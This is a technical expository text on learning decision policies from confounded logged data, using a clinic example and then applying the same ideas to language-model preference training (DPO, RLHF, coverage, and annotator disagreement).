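Even with a good proxy for the confounder, the value of a rarely given treatment is hard to estimate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework of Policy Learning for Contextual Bandit with Confounding*, therefore combine bridge functions with pessimism. They keep every bridge function that nearly solves the equations on the logged data, and choose the policy whose worst value over this set is highest. Their method also allows for contexts and test results that are missing from the clinic's records for reasons related to the missing values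 themselves, and uses the distribution of rewards to compensate.

Judging whether the tests are suitable proxies mostly requires medical knowledge. If both tests also respond to a recent meal, their errors are related and the equations give the wrong answer. With a third test, the director can partly check for such problems by solving the equations with different pairs of tests and comparing the results. If the results disagree, at least one pair is unsuitable. Agreement is weaker evidence that the pairs are suitable, because all three tests could share the same fault.

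### Variation that has nothing to do with the patient

An instrument is a variable that shifts the treatment, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose two doctors share the clinic on a rota that ignores severity. The first gives the drug to 95 per cent of severe cases and 15 per cent of mild ones, and the second to 85 and 5 per cent. Overall, 55 per cent of the first doctor's patients receive the drug and 69.625 per cent recover, compared with 45 and 67.875 per cent for the second doctor. Drug use is 10 percentage points higher under the first doctor and recovery is 1.75 points higher, so the estimated effect of the drug on the recovery rate is 1.75/10 = 0.175, which equals the true average effect.

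The answer is right because the two doctors' treatment rates differ by the same amount for severe and mild cases. If the doctors differed only in how often they treated mild cases, the calculation would give 0.05, which is the drug's effect on mild cases only. An instrument provides evidence only about patients whose treatment it changes. Analysts often avoid this problem by assuming that hidden causes add the same amount to the outcome under every treatment, but that assumption is false for the clinic's drug, which helps severe cases six times as much as mild ones.

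The instrument must also change the treatment often enough to give a precise estimate. With 1,000 patients per doctor, the difference in recovery rates has a standard error of 0.021. Dividing by 0.10, the difference in the doctors' rates of drug use, gives a standard error of 0.21 for the drug's effect, which is larger than the effect itself. The director would need about 200,000 patients to reduce it to 0.021, or 25 times that many if the doctors' drug use differed by only 2 points.

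With more treatments, she needs more kinds of variation, because two doctors give only two equations, which cannot determine the average outcomes of three treatments. As with proxies, the general condition is completeness, which describes what must vary in the log. It requires that no function of the recorded state and the treatment, other than zero, average to zero at every value of the instrument.

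Critics of instruments usually question the requirement that an instrument affect the outcome only through the treatment. A doctor who prescribes more might also explain the treatment better or arrange earlier follow-up. Data on recovery can't rule this out, so the director has to look for a source of variation that makes such effects unlikely. A lottery for a drug in short supply is better than a rota, because the same doctor can treat winners and losers. Chen and colleagues point out a less obvious danger in discarding incomplete records. If whether a record is complete depends on both the instrument and the patient, the instrument may be related to the hidden cause among the records that remain.

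### Records from more than one clinic

The director may want a guideline for a new clinic where both the patients and the doctors differ. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues showed how to get part of what she needs from each of two confounded logs.

Suppose frailty affects recovery, and treatment does not affect frailty. Clinic 1 has the same recovery rates as the new clinic for patients of equal frailty, but different proportions of frail patients. Clinic 2 has the right proportions, but its recovery rates differ because it provides other care. After the director has used instruments to remove the confounding at clinic 1, she finds these recovery rates:

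| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Other patients | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Clinic 1, 30 per cent frail | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| New clinic, 60 per cent frail | 0.62 | 0.64 |

If the new clinic won't record frailty and has to choose one option for everyone, it should not use the drug, although clinic 1 should. The director could not have learned this from either log alone. In this version of the method, she needs instruments for frailty as well as for treatment, because hidden causes may affect both. If the treatment changes the intermediate variable, she also needs proxies to work out that variable's distribution at clinic 2.

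Liao and colleagues then apply pessimism to the combined estimate. For sequential problems, both logs must cover the best policy at the new clinic, but not every policy. They measure coverage by the average squared ratio of that policy's occupancy to the log's distribution, rather than by the largest ratio. The frailty levels common at the new clinic must also occur at clinic 1. If each log has K trajectories, the loss shrinks as 1/√K, but the part from clinic 1 is divided by a constant L that measures how informative the instruments are. If L is half as large, the director needs four times as many trajectories from clinic 1 to compensate. This part of the theory also assumes normally distributed states with a known variance, because the instruments determine only the mean of the next state.

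In a simulation with a single decision, the full method's error in the estimated effects fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. The error leveled off near 0.30 without the instruments, near 0.24 with only the first source, and near 0.31 when both sources were pooled without adjustment. In a five-step version, the full method's loss fell to 0.005 with 32,000 trajectories, while the pooled regression's loss stayed near 0.44.

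Liao and colleagues built these simulations to meet the method's assumptions, so the results show that each ingredient is needed but don't show that real hospitals meet those assumptions. The director has to use medical knowledge to decide which parts of the process two clinics share. If she gets this wrong, the pessimistic step doesn't protect her, because its confidence set allows for sampling error and limited coverage but not for a mistaken assumption that two clinics are alike.

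### New data

A confounded log can still save effort when the director is able to treat new patients and record more about them. For patients on the drug, the linear regression in the earlier section on hidden confounding gave her the equation

w^o + 0.9w^h = 0.545,

where w^o is the recovery rate of mild cases on the drug and w^h is the difference that severity makes. The unknown coefficient 0.9, the share of severe cases among patients on the drug, depends only on the patients and the doctors' choices, not on recovery. If she now records severity for new patients and asks which treatment the old doctors would have chosen, she can estimate it without waiting to see who recovers.

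The equation links the two unknowns. If the director gives the drug to new mild cases and finds that w^o is 0.95, the equation gives w^h = (0.545 − 0.95)/0.9 = −0.45. The director thus learns, without testing the drug on severe cases again, that they recover on it half the time. Tennenholtz and colleagues build such equations into a learner that tries treatments on new patients, and prove that its regret improves by a factor related to the number of features the log recorded. The learner still needs new data for the directions that the equations don't determine.

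Sensitivity bounds are another way to combine old and new data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou take an optimistic algorithm similar to LinUCB and cap its value estimates at the upper bound from the confounded log, so the learner spends less time on actions that cannot be good. In a simulation with four steps and a valid Γ of 3, the cap cut total regret over 250 new trajectories by more than half. Treating the old records as unconfounded led to more than ten times as much regret as ignoring them. The cap is safe only if Γ is large enough, because a cap below the best treatment's true value could stop the learner from trying it.

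The most direct remedy is to randomise some of the logged decisions. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin for one patient in five and lets the doctors decide for the rest. After another 2,000 patients, about 200 randomised patients would have received the drug and 200 would not. Their recovery rates would be about 0.725 and 0.55, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.047, so the benefit would be clear. Using the two doctors as an instrument would take about 40,000 patients to give an equally precise estimate.

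For these 400 patients, Γ is 1 by design, and each treatment has a probability of one half at every level of severity. The coin removes the confounding and ensures coverage given the latent, even if nobody measures severity or knows that it matters. But the clinic has to record which patients it assigned by coin. If the clerk mixes them with the others, the director again has a log in which every action has ample probability but the averages are wrong.

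## Language-model preference data as a test case

Developers also train language models on logged data. Once a model can predict text, they have it write two responses to a prompt, ask a human annotator which is better, and use many such comparisons to train it further. The prompt is the context x, the whole response is the action a, and the model that wrote the logged responses (the reference model) is the behaviour policy π_b.

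This log contains choices instead of rewards. The Bradley–Terry model is usually used to relate the two. It assumes that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response with a reward 1 point higher is therefore preferred in 73 per cent of comparisons. Adding the same number to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only differences between rewards can be learned from the log.

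### Every response has positive probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last step, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, because each probability is proportional to e raised to the token's score. Positivity therefore holds even for gibberish, unless the developers exclude unlikely tokens when they generate text.

If a model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has probability 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). At a billion responses a second, the model would take about 40 trillion years on average to write it once.

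As before, the ratio π/π_b matters. A tiny probability is not a problem in itself, since nearly all long responses are this rare. A new policy that gives each of the 100 tokens probability 0.55 has a ratio of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, for this response, and a policy that always generates it has a ratio of 2^100.

### Training on comparisons alone

Developers usually want a policy π with a high average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model π_b. This divergence is the average of ln(π/π_b) over responses sampled from π. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for pursuing this goal using only the logged data. It replaces r(x, a) in the Bradley–Terry model with β ln[π(a | x)/π_b(a | x)] and searches for the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely.

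Suppose the reference model writes each of two equally good responses about half the time, and a third with probability 2^(−100). The log contains comparisons between only the first two, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two. A policy that writes each of them half the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes the third response 99 per cent of the time and splits the remaining 1 per cent equally between the first two.

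*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail even if its implied rewards are nearly right in absolute terms on the logged responses. In our example, with β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 on each of the first two responses leaves 9.5 per cent of the probability for the third. The paper's proof gives the third response zero probability under the reference model, which makes the KL divergence infinite. If that probability is 2^(−100) instead, the divergence is about 6.3 and the penalty is only 0.63. Positivity therefore makes the loss finite, but the policy still produces the unlogged response 9.5 per cent of the time.

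Song and colleagues guarantee that DPO works only if the uniform concentrability coefficient C is finite, and their bound on the loss is proportional to C. A softmax model always has a finite C, but here C is 2^100, so the bound is useless.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons. The policy then generates new responses, which the reward model scores, and the KL penalty applies to these responses too. If the scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under this objective can make a response at most e^20 (about 485 million) times as likely as it was before training. The third response would still have a probability below 10^(−21).

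Song and colleagues prove that RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, here 20. This condition is weaker, but the bad DPO policy is well within the limit, with a KL divergence of 6.3, so the constant in the theorem is still about 10^29. They acknowledge that this constant can be exponentially large. The theorem explains why generating new text helps, but not how many comparisons a developer needs.

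Song and colleagues' method adds a KL penalty on newly generated text to DPO. In their 2024 tests on summarising posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44 to 51 per cent and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Even at 49, a typical summary was about 2 × 10^21 times as likely under the new policy as under the reference model. There was therefore almost no coverage in the sense of probability ratios, and any improvement had to come from generalising across similar responses. They show in a linear example that DPO can find a best response missing from the log by generalising in this way.

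### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that every response has positive probability and show that the KL penalty can still be too weak. Their example has one prompt and four responses. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14 per cent chance that neither of the two rarest responses appears in the log. The learner knows that one of them is excellent and the other bad, but not which is which, and may guess wrong. For β = 0.05, the resulting policies are:

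| Response | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | Policy with KL penalty | Policy with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Rare, excellent | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare, bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.005 |
| Common, bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column uses their method, which adds a chi-squared penalty, proportional to the average of π/π_b under the new policy, to the KL penalty. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of this ratio, so a fitted reward of 1 easily outweighs it. Compared with always giving the safe response, the KL policy loses 0.48 and the chi-squared policy loses 0.003. Raising β to about 0.15 reduces the KL policy's loss to 0.03, but raising it further leaves too much probability on the common bad response.

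This is a form of pessimism and needs the data to cover only one good policy. The bound on its loss contains a factor e^(2R), where R is the range of rewards. The factor arises because, when one response nearly always wins, the comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

In 2024 tests on the same summarisation task, the new method and DPO had similar win rates under standard settings, at 56.5 and 55.8 per cent. After four passes through the data, the new method's win rate was 48 per cent and DPO's was 38 per cent. With four passes and β cut to 0.005, the new method's was 51.6 per cent and DPO's was 0.5 per cent.

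### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Developers can often ask annotators to compare new responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO when each round uses responses from the latest policy. Here C measures how well the reference model covers the target in feature space, and R bounds the size of the policy's parameters. To get within ε of the target parameters, any learner restricted to the original log needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Learning in rounds needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε).

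For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and some logarithms, learning from a fixed log requires a million comparisons, while collecting data in rounds requires about 39,000. Rounds require fewer because coverage improves as the policy approaches the target. Both approaches still need a first batch of roughly C comparisons.

Kim and colleagues can remove even this requirement by drawing half the responses from a distribution designed to cover all feature directions, and two rounds are then enough. But annotators would have to judge responses the model would hardly ever write, and computing this distribution currently means solving a separate problem for every prompt.

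### Why pretraining loss can mislead

Coverage also matters when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding. The learner then needs no human comparisons, but it has to write a correct answer before it can receive a reward for one.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model π̂ with the distribution π_D that produced its training data. It defines the coverage profile at N as the probability that a response drawn from π_D is at least N times as likely under π_D as under π̂. It proves that a small value is necessary and sufficient for success with best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

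The usual measure of pretraining, cross-entropy loss, instead depends on the average of ln(π_D/π̂). Suppose one response in a thousand is of a certain kind, and none of the 500 training examples includes it. A model fitted by maximum likelihood gives it probability zero, so the loss is infinite, but coverage fails for only 0.1 per cent of responses. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for some simple classes of sequence model, the KL divergence from the data grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the bound on coverage hardly depends on length.

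Researchers tested this by training small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. In one experiment, each graph had four valid paths, but the training data showed only one of them. That path was selected by one rule in 90 per cent of graphs and by the opposite rule in the rest. The model could not learn to tell from the prompt which rule applied. As training went on, the loss kept falling, but coverage improved and then got worse.

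To see why in a simplified case, suppose the model can apply either rule and uses the common one with probability q. The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.33 at q = 0.9, so training favours 0.9. But with five attempts per graph, the model finds the right path 97 per cent of the time at q = 0.5 and 94 per cent at q = 0.9, because at 0.9 it rarely uses the less common rule.

The profile depends on π_D, which is generally unknown, so *TailSFT* (2026) substitutes pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses is correct. Even pass@K is hard to measure when successes are rare. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that no success in 1,024 attempts shows only that the success probability is probably below 0.29 per cent. Of 377 programming problems, the base model solved 238 at least once, and a version trained further on mathematics and code solved 228. The trained version solved 12 problems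 that the base model had not and failed to solve 22 that it had, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues did not determine the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning. In experiments from August 2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* found that training that rewarded only complete success stalled when the base model almost never produced the desired behaviour.

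Good coverage at the start of training is not enough either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that coverage can become exponentially worse during training with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes highly rewarded responses more likely, with or without a KL penalty. For example, coverage can start to fall when a model writes a response with reward 0.5 with probability 0.69, one with reward 1 with probability 0.01, and one with reward 0 otherwise. The first update to increase the average reward makes the best response less likely, because the mediocre one gains so much probability.

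### Two populations with the same comparisons

So far, all annotators have shared one reward function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects annotators' judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's taste is one example, and it plays the same role as a patient's latent parameter.

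Suppose annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, and always choose the one they like better. ABC means that an annotator likes A best and C least.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Half the annotators | ABC | BAC |
| The other half | CBA | CAB |
| A preferred to B | 50% | 50% |
| A preferred to C | 50% | 50% |
| B preferred to C | 50% | 50% |

If each annotator makes one comparison, the two populations produce the same log, no matter how many annotators take part or how often each pair appears. But a developer should treat them differently, because a new user who prefers A to B has A as her favourite in the first population and C in the second. The ambiguity remains if annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise and score their favourite 2, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0. The two groups in each population then have opposite reward differences,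 so every preference rate is still 50 per cent.

The log may not even show which single response is best on average. Suppose annotators choose consistently, and a favourite is worth 1 point, a second choice 0.8 and a last choice nothing. B is the best response in the first population, with an average of 0.8, and A is the best in the second. Choosing the wrong one loses 0.3 points. In the earlier latent bandits with random doses, the log did determine the average reward of every action. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, anonymous comparisons do not determine average rewards when annotators differ.

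A third explanation is that nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the distinction between lasting differences in taste and indifference that a forced choice hides. A "no preference" button would help the developer tell the two apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. This can help detect hidden context and lets developers avoid responses that some people would strongly dislike. But no method can distinguish our two populations using only the pairwise rates, and the paper does not establish when the estimated distributions are accurate.

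### What richer answers add

Three responses have six possible rankings, so a population has five free proportions, but the log gives only three rates. The developer can get more information by asking each annotator to compare A with B and then B with C, which is a case of within-trajectory coverage. In the first population, B wins exactly one of each annotator's two comparisons, while in the second it wins both or neither.

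She could also ask for a full ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, who argue that binary comparisons can be insufficient when annotators differ in unrecorded ways. They recommend ternary feedback, on three responses at a time. Methods in this line of work alternate between estimating annotators' types and training a policy for each type.

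When there are four responses, rankings of three at a time cannot determine how common each full ranking is. The four responses have 24 possible rankings, which leaves 23 free proportions, but the four possible sets of three supply at most 20 independent equations. The developer therefore also needs an assumption about how tastes vary, such as a small number of types or rewards that are linear in known features.

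### How the mix of responses changes the result

If one Bradley–Terry reward function described everyone's preferences, the mix of responses in the log would affect only how precisely the developer could estimate it. When preferences differ between people, the mix can change how responses are ranked, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, which is essentially their average win rate against the logged responses.

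To see how the mix enters, suppose the log draws both responses in each pair independently from π_b. With unlimited data, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards r̂ satisfy, for every response i,

Σ_j π_b(j) σ(r̂_i − r̂_j) = Σ_j π_b(j) P(i beats j),

where a response beats itself half the time. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher fitted rewards, so the fitted rewards follow the win rates on the right. These depend on how common each rival is.

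Suppose 50 per cent of annotators rank the responses ABC, 40 per cent BCA and 10 per cent CAB. A then beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons and ties with C, while B beats C in 90 per cent. If C makes up less than a fifth of the logged responses, the fitted reward is higher for A than for B. If C is more common, the fitted reward is higher for B, so a developer could reverse the ranking of A and B just by logging more of C.

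Disagreement can also produce cycles. If the three rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes, and no reward function fits these rates. For such cases, Huang and colleagues consider a different goal, a policy that no rival beats on average. They prove that covering one such policy is not enough, because the learner has to know how its policy would do against rivals that may be missing from the log. Even with a concentrability coefficient of at most 2 and unlimited comparisons, every method falls short by at least 1/8 on one of two problems, on a scale where preferences run from −1 to 1.

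### Disagreement without confounding

The comparison with the clinic is imperfect because the doctors chose doses after seeing their patients' severity, whereas a reference model usually writes both responses before any annotator sees them. If the developer also assigns pairs to annotators at random, the annotators' tastes are independent of the logged responses. The log then has hidden heterogeneity without hidden confounding, as in the clinic where doctors chose every dose by coin toss. The recorded win rates are correct for this group of annotators, but users may have different tastes.

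Confounding can arise when the log comes from people using a product. Suppose half of users like long answers and approve of 90 per cent of them, while the other half approve of 30 per cent. If the product assigned long answers at random, their approval rate would be 60 per cent. If users can instead switch on a "detailed" mode, and only those who like long answers do so, the logged approval rate will be 90 per cent.
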